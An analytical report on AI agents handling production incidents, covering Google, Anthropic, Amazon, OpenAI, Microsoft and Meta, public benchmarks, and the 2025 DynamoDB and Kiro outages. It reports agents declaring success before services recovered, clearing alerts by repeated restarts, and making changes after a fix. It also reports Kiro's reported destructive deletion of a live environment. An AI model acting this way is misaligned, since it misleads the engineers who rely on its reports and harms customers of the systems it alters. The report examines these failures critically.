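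A test on a past incident can show that the agent chose the same drain as the engineer, but if the agent chose a different one, the test can't show what would have happened. Past incidents also can't represent failures that have never occurred. Google expects AI to help its programmers produce up to four times as much code, which will probably bring new kinds of failure. Approval at L2 is a useful addition to the tests because it lets Google see the agent's proposals for current incidents before they take effect.

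### How agents do on public tests

Outsiders can compare these agents only through public tests. The models of the time did poorly on the best-known early ones. In *ITBench* (2025), agents resolved 11.4% of the reliability scenarios. In *OpenRCA* (2025), which uses recorded data from three companies' systems, the best agent found the correct cause of 11.34% of the 335 failures.

Scores have risen a lot since then. Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) turned part of ITBench into a diagnosis test with 59 tasks. An agent that misses any cause scores zero. One that finds them all loses marks for naming anything else, so an agent that names two causes correctly plus one component that wasn't a cause scores two-thirds. The best score was 47% in May 2026. By late November, Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* listed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol first with 56.2%.

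*How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (Gopal and Krishnan, 2026) reports the strongest published results on the original OpenRCA test. *OpenRCA 2.0* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a new set of 500 failures and checks whether agents can also trace how each fault spread. All these tests use recorded data, so the agent can't repair anything. *SREGym*, *Incident-Arena* and *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) use live systems. In *SRE-Marathon*, an agent has to deal with about 60 overlapping faults in one run.

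| Test | What the agent has to do | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITBench-AA | Find the causes in recorded data | Best: 56.2% | Artificial Analysis |
| OpenRCA | Find the causes in recorded data | Best: 34% to 47%, depending on the system | Gopal and Krishnan |
| OpenRCA 2.0 | Name the exact set of causes | Average of 11 models: 20.7% | Fang and colleagues |
| SREGym | Diagnose and stop a live failure | Best: 60.7% for both together | Clark and colleagues |
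| Incident-Arena | Repair a live system under load | Best: 64.3% | Fu and colleagues |
| SRE-Marathon | Handle about 60 overlapping faults | Best: 41.3 points out of 100 | Tian and colleagues |

The percentages measure different things, so they can't be ranked against each other. The SREGym results also come from models that were several generations old by late 2026, while *Incident-Arena* includes GPT-6 Astra, which had the highest average score.

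Few of these tests include a human score. Fu and colleagues cite a database test that does, in which human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of cases, compared with 17.9% for the best automated system.

In *Incident-Arena*, finding the right repair was often easier than the rest of the task. Agents typically took their first correct action 3.3 minutes into the hour they were given. In 1,638 runs they did everything in the reference solution, but 41% of those runs failed. In about half of these failures, the agent declared success before the service had recovered. In most of the others, it broke a safety condition, often by making further changes after it had already fixed the fault. More reasoning helped little. Among the models with five effort settings, the success rate rose from 39.2% at the lowest setting to 43.8% at the highest.

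AI Operator stops when the alert clears, but an alert can clear while the fault remains. Clark and colleagues point out that an agent could pass 8 of 18 repair problems in ITBench by repeatedly restarting programs until the alert cleared. Google has a second check, because Actus monitors the system after each change to see whether the mitigation worked, but the strength of that check isn't public.

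Agents also handle unfamiliar failures poorly. On problems carried over from older tests, the three strongest agents in *SREGym* both diagnosed and stopped 58% to 64% of the failures. On 13 problems of new kinds, they did so for only 15% to 28%. When one of these problems simulated a damaged disk, every agent that Clark and colleagues examined blamed the application's code, and none suggested checking the disk.

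The results of *SRE-Marathon* look the worst, with no method repairing more than 2.4% of the faults while they were active. But the conditions were harsh. About six faults were active at once, each lasted only 4 to 12 minutes, and the researchers used fairly cheap models on a budget of less than $8 per run. It is more telling that a simple rule-based program scored 33.5, higher than all but one of the AI methods. This supports the principle in Google's companion post that automation which already works without AI need not be replaced. With one of the two models, four of the agents left users with 24% to 51% more disruption than if nobody had acted.

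Google's agents may well do better on Google's systems than these scores suggest, because local knowledge makes a large difference. The best OpenRCA results came from a system with a file of hints about the faults. Without its knowledge base, it scored between 10% and 16%. When Gopal and Krishnan extracted similar rules from one group of past failures and applied them to a related system, the share of correct answers rose from 14.1% to 35.9%. Google has thousands of past incidents to learn from, as well as models it has trained on its own tools.

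AI Operator can also decline an incident, whereas most public tests count a missing answer as a failure. An agent that is right 60% of the time overall might be right 99% of the time on the 20% of incidents that look most routine. L3 could be reasonable for those incidents if the agent passed the rest to engineers. But the agent, or Actus, would have to recognise which incidents were really routine, and an outage can begin with an ordinary policy change, as the one in June 2025 did.

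## AI companies using their own models to keep those models running

When an AI company's language model fails, engineers may ask an agent to help repair the system that the agent itself runs on. Anthropic has published the most detail about this. In its accounts from 2026, Claude does a growing share of the investigation, while engineers still decide on most of the repairs.

### Reading the logs

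Alex Palcuie, who works on the team that keeps Claude available, said in a March 2026 conference talk, *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, that Claude does not fix Anthropic's incidents. He said the team would not be hiring so many engineers if a model could do the on-call work. But since about January, he had been asking Claude about failures before opening his monitoring dashboards. In an interview for the conference, QCon London (2026), he said the model sometimes finds the problem faster than an engineer can and sometimes "feels like an overconfident junior".

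Claude is best at gathering evidence. It can query many systems at once and read thousands of lines of logs without losing concentration. On New Year's Eve, requests to the Claude Opus 4.5 model began to fail, and Palcuie asked Claude to investigate. Within seconds, it traced the errors to image-processing code that had been live for weeks without trouble. It then read some of the failing requests and found that each contained exactly 22 images. About 200 accounts were sending such requests, and all of them had started that night.

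Claude then checked when these accounts were opened. It found about 4,000 accounts from the same period with the same email address pattern, 3,800 of which had never sent a request. New ones had appeared at a steady rate of nine a minute. Claude concluded that this was fraud. Palcuie says he would have looked only at the errors, reported a bug to another team and not contacted the account-abuse staff that evening.

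Claude had a file, written by Palcuie, explaining how a request travels through Anthropic's systems, and another file describing where to find the company's data. With such preparation, even inexperienced staff can investigate quickly. A new colleague with no on-call training used Claude to find the line of code behind a series of crashes before Palcuie had finished reading two pages of logs.

### A lost cache that looks like extra demand

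Claude did much worse at explaining one graph. The failure that produced the graph involves the key-value (KV) cache, which lets a model reuse earlier computations instead of repeating them.

A language model produces text one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the earlier ones. For every token, the model computes two lists of numbers, called a key and a value, which it uses when it processes later tokens. These lists don't change, so the server stores them in a cache. Without the cache, the model would have to reprocess the whole text at every step, and 1,000 tokens would take 1 + 2 + … + 1,000 = 500,500 token computations instead of 1,000.

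The servers first process the whole prompt in one pass, called prefill, which fills the cache. They then generate the answer token by token. If a fault destroys the cache, they have to repeat the prefill for many conversations at once, which takes a lot of computing power that nobody had planned for.

Suppose the prefill servers can handle 1,500 prompts a second and normally receive 1,000. A fault then erases part of the cache, so another 1,000 prompts a second have to be reprocessed. The servers now receive 2,000 a second and start to return errors, although users are sending no more messages than before.

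On Palcuie's graphs of these incidents, the number of requests roughly doubles just as the errors appear, and later both fall together. Every time, Claude said that demand had risen and that Anthropic needed more servers. A real surge in demand would produce the same pattern, so an engineer can't tell it from a cache failure using the graphs alone. In the example above, an engineer could tell them apart by counting the messages users send, which would double in a surge but stay at 1,000 a second after a cache failure. Adding servers might absorb some of the load but wouldn't fix the cache.

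Palcuie had corrected Claude on this six or seven times. A note in its instructions prevents this error, but he expects Claude to mistake correlation for causation in other situations that no note covers. He also thinks a new engineer would immediately believe the capacity explanation. For these reasons, he did not trust language models to handle incidents. Anthropic has since released much stronger models but does not seem to have reported whether they read the graph correctly.

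### Experiments on crashing training jobs

In a case Anthropic described in June 2026, Claude took about two hours to trace the crashes of tens of thousands of training jobs to a debugging flag. This problem suited the model better because Claude could change one setting, run the job again and see whether it still crashed. If a job crashes with the flag on and runs with it off, and nothing else has changed, the flag is almost certainly part of the cause. That is much stronger evidence than a correlation between two measurements. Engineers can't investigate most failures of the live service this way, because they would have to keep breaking it for users.

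Anthropic counts the training crash among the most open-ended tasks its staff give to Claude. Claude's success rate on such tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged the results, counting a session as successful if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. A session with a mistake that neither the user nor the judge noticed would therefore count as a success.

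As of May 2026, Claude was also the author of more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, which the company's engineers have to keep running. In the second quarter, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality.

Some of this code makes the service more reliable. In April, Claude shipped over 800 fixes that made one class of API errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge thought the work would have taken a person four years. Claude also reviews proposed changes before they merge. Anthropic tested the reviewer on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. But if eight times as much code brought eight times as many of these bugs, more than five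 times as many as before would still get past the reviewer.

### First response to build and test failures

Before new code joins Anthropic's codebase, a continuous integration (CI) system builds it and runs automated tests. Anthropic's *Claude on call* explains how Claude became the first responder when the CI system itself fails.

Fixed rules raise alerts, and Claude checks each one against criteria the team has written to decide whether to wake the engineer on call or leave the problem until morning. For example, it might wake the engineer if more than 2% of requests fail for over five minutes outside a planned release. This gives Claude real authority, because if it wrongly leaves an alert until morning, hours may pass before anyone notices the failure.

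Claude can read the team's metrics, logs, code, alert history and Slack conversations, and check the state of the computing cluster. One agent divides the investigation among several others and combines their findings into a report. The median time from the start of an incident to Claude's first analysis is 14 minutes, and at its fastest Claude has named the cause within four minutes. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude is sometimes wrong at first but gives no error rate, so the median measures only how soon engineers receive an analysis, whether or not it is correct.

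In one incident, about 44 tests on a new service stopped running. Claude found that someone had turned on a feature flag that morning and said the flag was safe to turn off. The engineer on call asked a colleague to do so, and three minutes later Claude confirmed that the problem was gone.

Claude is more limited in what it can change than in what it can read. It may recommend draining part of the cluster or explain how to add capacity, but most often it writes a code fix, which the on-call engineer reviews, merges and deploys. This is close to L1 on Google's scale. A separate agent with more freedom releases new code to a small share of traffic, watches for problems, and automatically turns the feature flag up or down. It runs with the permissions of the engineer who built it, which Google's reliability engineers warn against.

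After each incident, Claude adds the cause and the fix to a file of lessons, which it reads at the start of every new investigation, so a wrong entry could mislead all later investigations. Palcuie had found that Claude's incident reviews were readable and convincing but jumped to a single root cause, when most incidents have several. His team therefore asks Claude to mark anything it is unsure about, and a review becomes official only after people have settled every marked point. The CI team is less strict about its lessons file, which Claude updates by itself and engineers can edit.

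A mistake in the CI system is usually less serious than one in the servers that answer users, because it mainly delays engineers. But the CI system also tests the code that Claude writes, so if Claude missed a fault that had turned off some of those tests, bugs in its own code could get through more easily. Anthropic still requires every change to have a named human owner and an approval before it merges.

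### Amazon's triage agent for Kiro

Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, passes its users' requests to models from several companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek. The team that runs this service uses an agent to triage alarms, working out whether an alarm is real, what has broken and who is affected. Kiro itself was involved in an Amazon outage in December 2025.

*How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an alarm at 2:33 on a Sunday morning, when one model's answers began to stall halfway through. Monitoring software opened a ticket, and a dispatcher program started an agent to investigate it. The agent established what the alarm covered, then measured the failures, sorted them by type, ruled out explanations that didn't fit, and posted its findings with a link to the query behind each claim. This took 13 minutes and 35 seconds.

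The agent confirmed that customers were affected and narrowed the cause to a bug in the live system or a capacity problem. An engineer then read the evidence and chose between fixing the bug and passing the problem to another team. Claude had confused much the same two explanations at Anthropic, so the agent did well to leave the question open.

A week earlier, the agent had investigated another apparent shortage of capacity. It matched every error to the part of the service that had handled the request, and found that 96.5% of the errors came from two isolated groups of servers. A shortage affecting the whole model should have caused errors more widely, so the agent looked for a difference between the groups and suspected uneven quotas. Checking the quotas exposed a bug in another system that Kiro depends on. Somarouthu says an engineer could have done all this, but not in the middle of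 an incident on a weekend night.

The agent only reads data in 96.9% of its tool calls. The other calls, about one in 32, can change something, even if only the text of a ticket. The share of read-only calls is a poor measure of safety, because one bad change can do more harm than a thousand queries. The agent's permissions are more reassuring, because it has read-only access to the Amazon cloud accounts it examines and so can't restart a server there.

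The lead investigator uses the strongest model available and sends simpler tasks to cheaper ones. For hard judgements, the agent puts the same question to models from three providers. If they disagree, it gathers more evidence. Agreement is less informative, since models from different companies can share a mistake.

The agent also has 107 written playbooks for particular kinds of failure. Its prompt contains only an index of them, and the agent opens a playbook when a ticket matches. Including them all would fill the prompt with instructions for alarms that hadn't gone off. After an unfamiliar incident, the agent drafts a new playbook for engineers to review.

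### Similar agents at OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta

OpenAI's on-call engineers at first used the company's coding agent, Codex, mostly for advice. In an early OpenAI guide, one engineer described pasting in an error report and asking where to find the relevant code. By February 2026 the company was using Codex more widely. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) reports that researchers used Codex to monitor and debug that model's training run, and that engineers used it to find out why a cache was working poorly. The engineers already knew that the cache was the problem, which made the task easier than the one Claude kept failing.

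GPT-5.3-Codex also adjusted the size of GPU clusters during its own launch as traffic rose and fell, directly changing the system that serves it. OpenAI doesn't say whether a person approved each change or what limits it placed on the model.

The online publication Every visited OpenAI's infrastructure teams and described a more modest stage of automation. A coding agent once repaired a failed data export while the researcher who needed the data and the engineer on call were asleep. But people still reviewed every proposed code change, and agents that monitor live systems around the clock were only planned. The number of proposed changes reaching one team had risen five- to tenfold in a year. Some came from staff who didn't fully understand the code they had submitted and couldn't help when it broke.

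Microsoft claims the largest scale. Its Azure SRE Agent, which it also sells to customers, investigates failures across the company's cloud services and can repair some of them by itself. In April, *How we build and use Azure SRE Agent with agentic workflows* (AbdulAziz, 2026) reported that the agent had handled more than 35,000 incidents autonomously in nine months. By August, *Try Azure SRE Agent with no always-on charges* (Microsoft, 2026) reported that it had processed 1.5 million incidents and resolved "up to 50%" of them without people.

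Half of 1.5 million would be 750,000, more than 20 times the April figure. The agent may have spread very quickly, but more likely the 50% comes from the best-performing services or Microsoft changed what it counts. Microsoft also reports that one team's average time to mitigation fell from 40.5 hours with people alone to three minutes. Most of the 40.5 hours was probably waiting, because no engineer works on an ordinary incident that long without a break.

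*Teaching AI to Fight Fires* (Mitra, 2026) describes agents at Meta that have investigated over 1,000 incidents. Mitra leads reliability work on the recommendation models behind Facebook and Instagram. The median time from detecting a failure to mitigating it fell by 60%, from about 9.5 hours to 3.8. The account also includes the agents' mistakes, which makes it more useful. Their first hypothesis is correct about 40% of the time.

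Mitra also reports that the agent's top hypothesis matches a senior engineer's in about 80% of cases, which is a measure of agreement, not accuracy. If both figures cover the same incidents and hypotheses, the engineers were right at most 60% of the time, made up of at most 40% when they agreed with the agent and 20% when they disagreed. The figures may instead refer to different stages, one to the agent's first guess within minutes and the other to a later comparison with the engineer.

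In one of Mitra's examples, someone changed a setting at 1:17 a.m. and errors rose at 1:22. The agent blamed the change with "85% confidence", based on the timing. It had also checked for new code, feature flags and unhealthy machines and found nothing, which made it less likely to be repeating the mistake that Claude made with the cache. The agent proposed restoring the old setting, and the engineer approved. Undoing a change also tests the diagnosis, because errors that continue afterwards probably have another cause.

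Meta's agents are still most useful for proposing causes, while a person decides what to do. The company is beginning to let them make simple, reversible changes during business hours, with an engineer watching. In a separate talk, Meta (2026) described adding guardrails against destructive actions as it gives agents more access. Meta (2026) also reports that agents that look for wasted computing power can cut about ten hours of investigation to 30 minutes and then prepare a code change for a person to review.

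### When the model needed for the repair is down

According to his InfoQ biography, Palcuie has to "fix Claude without Claude when it goes down". This is a circular dependency, in which a system has to be working before anyone can repair it.

Claude is unavailable often enough for this to matter. In late August 2026, Anthropic (2026) listed 90-day uptime of 99.46% for its API and 99.38% for Claude Code, the coding agent that Palcuie uses, or about 12 and 13 hours of downtime. The risk of losing Claude during an incident is much higher for Palcuie's team than the roughly one in 200 that an engineer at another company might expect, because the team most needs help when Claude is down. *Elevated errors on Claude models* (Anthropic, 2026) records a 35-minute outage on February 4 that affected the website, the API and Claude Code together. Anthropic does not seem to have said whether its engineers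 have a separate way to reach the model.

Many failures are partial. On New Year's Eve, some requests to Claude Opus 4.5 were failing, but Claude still worked well enough to investigate them. A crash in the training cluster also shouldn't affect the finished models that serve users. The dependence is worst in a complete outage, or when a fault makes the model slow or unreliable without stopping it. Engineers will open a dashboard if the model doesn't answer, but they may not realize they need to if it gives them a poor answer, and may follow it.

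Kiro's use of several providers protects its triage agent if one company's model fails. But the agent runs on the command-line program that Kiro sells to customers, and that program sends its requests through the service the agent investigates. Unless Amazon has given the agent another route to the models, a complete failure of the service would cut it off from all of them. Microsoft similarly gives the Azure SRE Agent a separate instance of itself "to maintain itself", according to AbdulAziz. A second instance helps if only the first one breaks, but not if both rely on a model or network that has gone down.

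Companies that buy access to models can switch to another provider when theirs fails. GitLab's *AI Gateway*, a set of written instructions for its staff, explains how. Changing the model normally requires a new release and takes 30 to 60 minutes, so GitLab added a setting that lets engineers do it faster. But several providers can fail at once. In November 2025 a fault at Cloudflare, a company that carries much of the internet's traffic, took down ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity for about three hours, according to *The Model API Is Tier 0 Now* (2026) on the blog tianpan.co. An AI company that used a competitor's model as a backup would also have to give it access to private code and logs. The company might prefer to keep a copy of its own model on separate machines, with its own network connection, for emergencies only.

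Older tools are a safer backup because they don't need a language model. Meta's *DrP* (2025) describes software that runs investigation steps engineers programmed in advance. More than 300 teams use the software, and it performs 50,000 analyses a day. At Anthropic, the CI system's alerts still come from fixed rules, so engineers would hear about a failure even if Claude couldn't explain it.

In the worst outages, people may have to switch off automation that is still working. In December 2024 a configuration change at Meta caused routing errors in every region, and restoring the old configuration didn't fix them. According to Mitra, engineers halted AI training, blocked new software releases and disabled the systems that normally repair themselves, to prevent further damage. Staff also had to restart data centre equipment by hand, and full recovery took several days. Mitra argues that an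 agent could have spotted the bad change within a minute, before the errors spread. That may be true, but an agent that didn't spot it in time might have lost its connection to the data it needed.

People therefore remain the last backup, and the spread of AI-written code makes their job harder. If Claude wrote the program that has failed and Claude is down, an engineer may have to repair code that no person has fully understood. By Meta's figures, working without the agent would lengthen a typical incident from 3.8 hours to 9.5. That estimate assumes that engineers would still be as skilled as they were before the agent arrived, but Palcuie worries that they will lose the skill.

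## Two Amazon outages in 2025

In October 2025, a bug in conventional automation disrupted a large part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division. The software could not repair the damage, so engineers had to do it by hand. In December, a much smaller AWS outage followed changes that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, made to a live system. AWS has explained the October failure in detail, but Amazon and the Financial Times disagree about what caused the December one.

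### How DynamoDB lost its address

DynamoDB is a database that AWS's customers and many of its own services depend on. Programs find it through the domain name system (DNS), which translates names into numerical addresses. These addresses belong to load balancers, which distribute requests among servers. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of DNS records, which have to change whenever AWS adds capacity or hardware fails. There are too many records to maintain by hand, so software updated them in a closed loop.

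One program, the Planner, monitored the load balancers and regularly produced a new plan listing which load balancers to use and how much traffic to send to each of them. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, applied the plans. The copies ran independently in separate parts of the region so that updates would continue if one failed.

Before an Enactor started a plan, it checked once that the plan was newer than the last one applied. It then worked through the list of names, which was normally very quick. On the night of October 19, one Enactor in Northern Virginia was unusually slow. The table uses invented plan numbers to show what happened next.

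| Step | Event | Plan behind DynamoDB's main name |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enactor A picks up plan 100 and confirms that it is newer than plan 99 | 99 |
| 2 | A gets stuck on other names while the Planner produces newer plans | 99 |
| 3 | Enactor B applies plan 130 to every name and starts deleting old plans | 130 |
| 4 | A, relying on its earlier check, applies plan 100 | 100 |
| 5 | B deletes plan 100 because it is so old | None |

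Deleting the plan removed every address for DynamoDB's main name in the region, so programs that looked up the name got an empty answer. Programmers call this kind of bug a race condition, because the result depends on the order in which the processes act. Either a second check just before step 4 or a rule against deleting a plan still in use would have prevented it.

The loop could not repair the damage because Enactors apply a new plan by replacing the current one, and the current plan was gone. AWS describes this only as an inconsistent state. All three Enactors were stuck in the same way, and this race could not have happened with only one.

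### What engineers did by hand

The failure began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, and engineers traced it to the DNS records within 50 minutes. By 1:15 a.m. they had applied temporary fixes that reconnected some internal services and repaired tools needed for the rest of the recovery. They had restored all the records by 2:25 a.m., 2 hours and 37 minutes after the failure began.

Most of the outage came after DynamoDB recovered. EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers, uses a program that has to check in with every physical server every few minutes to keep a lease on it. Those checks needed DynamoDB, so the leases had been expiring since midnight. When DynamoDB came back, the program tried to renew them all at once. The renewals took so long that they timed out and went back into the queue, and the program stopped making progress.

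AWS had no established procedure for this. After trying several fixes, engineers limited the incoming work at 4:14 a.m. and restarted some of the machines running the program, which cleared its queues. The program had renewed every lease by 5:28 a.m. New virtual servers could then start, but a backlog of network settings left many without a working connection until 10:36 a.m.

This backlog disrupted another automatic system, which checks the health of load balancers and removes any that seem to have failed. Some checks failed only because network settings had not arrived, so the system kept removing healthy equipment and putting it back. The extra work overloaded the system and triggered an automatic failover that took still more capacity out of service. AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m., and at 9:36 a.m. engineers switched the failover off, which brought the healthy equipment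 back. They turned it on again that afternoon. This was a real override, because the service worked better without the automation, but customers had already had connection errors for about four hours.

AWS says the event ended at 2:20 p.m., about 14 and a half hours after it began, while Amazon wrote in a running update that all services were back to normal by 3:01 p.m. But AWS did not finish restoring the systems of some customers of Redshift, a data-analysis service, until 4:05 the next morning. The event disrupted services including Snapchat, Fortnite, Venmo and Amazon's own Alexa, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

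Many customers who wanted to step in themselves could not sign in to the AWS console for the first hour and a half, or open a support case until 2:40 a.m. The support site had moved to another region as designed, but a separate system sent it invalid account data, which locked out legitimate users.

AWS then disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition and add protection against incorrect plans. It didn't explain how it would update the records in the meantime, but DynamoDB could evidently run without this automation for a while. AWS also decided to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove after failed health checks, and to test the lease recovery that had gone wrong.

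### The Kiro outage and Amazon's reply

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported on a 13-hour AWS outage in December that the company had not announced. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the newspaper's account, which came from four people familiar with the matter. Engineers had let Kiro make certain changes, and it decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment", the collection of cloud resources in which a program runs.

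Deleting and recreating an environment can be a sensible way to clear a fault in a test system, but in a live system customers lose the service until someone rebuilds it. The public accounts do not explain why the rebuild took 13 hours.

The service was AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending. It failed in one of the two AWS regions in mainland China. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, argues that the failure took Cost Explorer down for all of AWS's mainland China operation. That would fit Amazon's description if the service ran from only one of the two regions. Either way, the harm was tiny compared with that of the October outage.

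Amazon published a rebuttal a day after the report, attributing the interruption to user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and not to AI. It said the work had been done under the wrong set of permissions, which could have caused the same problem with any developer tool or a manual change. Amazon called the event extremely limited, with no effect on computing, storage, databases, AI services or any of its hundreds of other services, and said no customer had contacted it about the interruption. It said it had added safeguards anyway because it tries to learn from small failures as well as large ones.

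According to The Decoder, Amazon also told reporters that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence and that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with them. Amazon said that, by default, Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts. It said the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", which it called a problem of access control and not of AI autonomy.

The Financial Times also described a second outage, involving another Amazon coding assistant, Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had taken place elsewhere in Amazon. Amazon therefore disputes which part of the company the event affected, but not that it occurred.

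Amazon disputed the newspaper's account, but both accept that an engineer used Kiro on a live system with more access than AWS had intended. The newspaper also reported that such changes normally need a second person's approval, and that this one did not get it. Amazon seems to agree, though it has not said so outright. It later made peer review mandatory for production access, which would have been unnecessary if an effective rule had already covered the change.

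Amazon called the interruption brief, but its statements neither confirm nor deny that it lasted 13 hours. They also leave out what Kiro did.

### What "user error" and "AI error" mean

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to correct one wrong figure in a billing report, and the agent deletes the billing system to rebuild it. The outage would not have happened if no one had given the agent enough access to delete the system, or if the agent had not chosen to delete it.

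"User error" would mean that a person gave the agent an instruction, permission or approval that a careful engineer would have withheld. "AI error" would mean that the agent chose an action that a competent engineer with the same information would have avoided. The same outage can involve both, so evidence for one is not evidence against the other.

Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the environment, so the permissions made the outage possible. But an engineer might hold such a role for years without deleting anything important, and Amazon's argument doesn't explain why Kiro deleted the environment.

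It still makes sense to concentrate on permissions, because agents are known to make bad choices sometimes and nobody can yet train the problem away completely. Whoever sets an agent's access should assume that it will eventually try something destructive. AWS could correct a badly configured role in an afternoon and be confident that it would stay corrected.

But AWS did not apply the same reasoning to the October outage. People had written the Enactor's code, including the check that went out of date, yet AWS blamed a "latent defect" in its automation and not the engineers who had missed it. If AWS treats a conventional program's bad action as a fault in the program, it is hard to see why it should treat an agent's bad action only as a fault in its user.

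The label matters partly because it affects what a company does next. AWS could trace the October failure to an exact sequence of events, change the code and test that the sequence no longer caused harm. Amazon could not fix a poor judgement by Kiro in that way, but it could measure how often Kiro made such judgements. A company that records each case as user error has less reason to measure this.

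The phrase "user error" also leaves unclear who made the mistake. The engineer who started Kiro may not have set up the role, and "broader permissions than expected" suggests that the role's access surprised someone at AWS. If an administrator had granted too much access months earlier, the engineer's only mistake may have been trusting the limits AWS had set.

The OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, treats the event as an AI malfunction and describes Kiro's changes as unauthorised. AI wrote the summary, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, does not endorse these entries as its official view. The word "unauthorised" fits neither side's account. The newspaper's sources, for example, said that engineers had let Kiro make changes.

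### What would settle the dispute

A few records and tests would answer most of the question.

| Evidence | Would point to a person's mistake | Would point to Kiro's |
|---|---|---|
| The instructions | The engineer asked for a rebuild, or left out that the system was live | The engineer asked for a small repair to a live system |
| The approvals | The engineer approved a clearly described deletion | Kiro described the deletion misleadingly, or went beyond what the engineer had approved |
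| Repeat runs on a copy of the system | Kiro rarely deletes the environment unless told to | Kiro often deletes it |
| The same task given to engineers | Many of them also choose to delete it | Almost none do |

The approvals matter most because Amazon relies on the claim that Kiro asks for approval before acting. But Kiro's documentation page *Privacy and security*, updated in August 2026, describes a default mode in which Kiro edits files without waiting for review. In that mode, it asks before running a command unless the command matches the user's list of trusted commands.

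If those settings already applied in December 2025, the deletion could have happened in at least three ways: the engineer approved it, the trusted list allowed it, or Kiro edited a configuration file that another system then applied automatically. The trusted list can easily be too broad because Kiro checks only the beginning of each command. A user who trusts every command starting with the name of an installation program also trusts one that installs something and then deletes a folder.

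If Kiro used the engineer's credentials, AWS's ordinary logs might not show whether Kiro or the engineer acted. The Financial Times reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator, with the same permissions. AWS's guidance for customers, *AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission*, warns that when agents reuse a person's credentials, their actions can't be told apart in the audit logs. It rates the risk as high and recommends a separate identity for each type of agent, much like the ones Google gives its agents. Kiro's own record of the session might still show what it proposed and what the engineer approved.

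Amazon presumably has that record, since it wrote an internal report on the outage, but TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* notes that the company never published the report. AWS promises a public summary only after failures with broad and significant effects on customers, and an interruption to one cost-reporting tool probably would not qualify. Outsiders therefore have only an account from four unnamed people and a reply from Amazon, which sells Kiro.

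Amazon says it has seen no evidence of more mistakes with AI tools, but this is also hard to interpret without knowing how much those tools are used. Suppose engineers cause one outage for every 10,000 changes they make to live systems, and agents have caused two outages. If agents made 20,000 changes, their record is the same as the engineers'. If they made only 2,000, their record would look bad, because an agent as safe as an engineer would cause two or more outages less than 2% of the time. Amazon has published neither the engineers' outage rate nor the number of changes agents made. The number of changes by agents was probably rising quickly, since Engadget reports that managers wanted 80% of developers to use AI coding tools every week.

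On the available evidence, the most likely explanation is that both the permissions and Kiro's reported choice to delete and recreate the environment were at fault. Amazon has admitted the problem with the permissions. It denies that AI was to blame, but its statements do not address the report about Kiro's choice. We would need to see the instructions and approvals to judge how much of the blame belongs to the engineer.

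### What changed afterwards

The only new safeguards Amazon has named are mandatory peer review for production access and staff training. The peer review could mean that a second person has to review every change to a live system, or only the decision to give someone access to it. If every change were reviewed, a colleague would probably have questioned the deletion, but if only access were reviewed, an agent could still choose a destructive action once it had access. A role that could modify the environment but not delete it would have protected it more directly, without depending on how carefully anyone read a request.

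Quinn, who writes a newsletter about AWS, points out that peer review needs engineers and that Amazon has been laying off thousands of staff. He objects to Amazon crediting AI when the work goes well and blaming its engineers when something breaks, but he doesn't consider AI coding tools uniquely dangerous.

AWS has also made it easier for customers to set different permissions for agents and people. In an April 2026 post, AWS said that the servers it runs to connect agents to its services now label each request an agent makes through them. This lets customers write a rule that allows an engineer to delete a database but blocks the same request from the engineer's agent. AWS has not said whether its own staff use Kiro under such a rule.

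Amazon's shopping site failed repeatedly in March 2026. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports four serious incidents in a week, one of which kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. The Financial Times and CNBC, which saw internal documents, reported that a paper prepared for a meeting about the failures listed changes made with generative AI as a factor in a longer trend, but that someone deleted the reference before the meeting.

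Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In the incident involving the tool, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon again called this user error, but added that its systems had let the error spread further than it should have. The AI was in advisory mode and a person made the change, so a rule requiring human approval would not have been enough by itself. The engineer also needed to check the advice against a source other than the wiki.

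CNBC reported that Dave Treadwell, the executive responsible for the shopping site's infrastructure, told staff that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established and promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most important systems. NDTV, citing Business Insider, described a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 such systems that required two reviews and written documentation for each change. Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools. The report and the denial could both be true if the two reviews applied to every change, whether a person or an AI tool had written it.

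Larger AWS failures in 2026 had other causes. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) includes drone strikes on AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, and a cooling failure in the eastern United States. It also includes a February outage at Cloudflare caused by a bug similar to the DynamoDB one. A conventional clean-up program, with no AI involved, treated an empty value as an instruction to remove every address range on a list. It withdrew about 1,100 of them, a quarter of the total, before engineers stopped it, and the outage lasted six hours.

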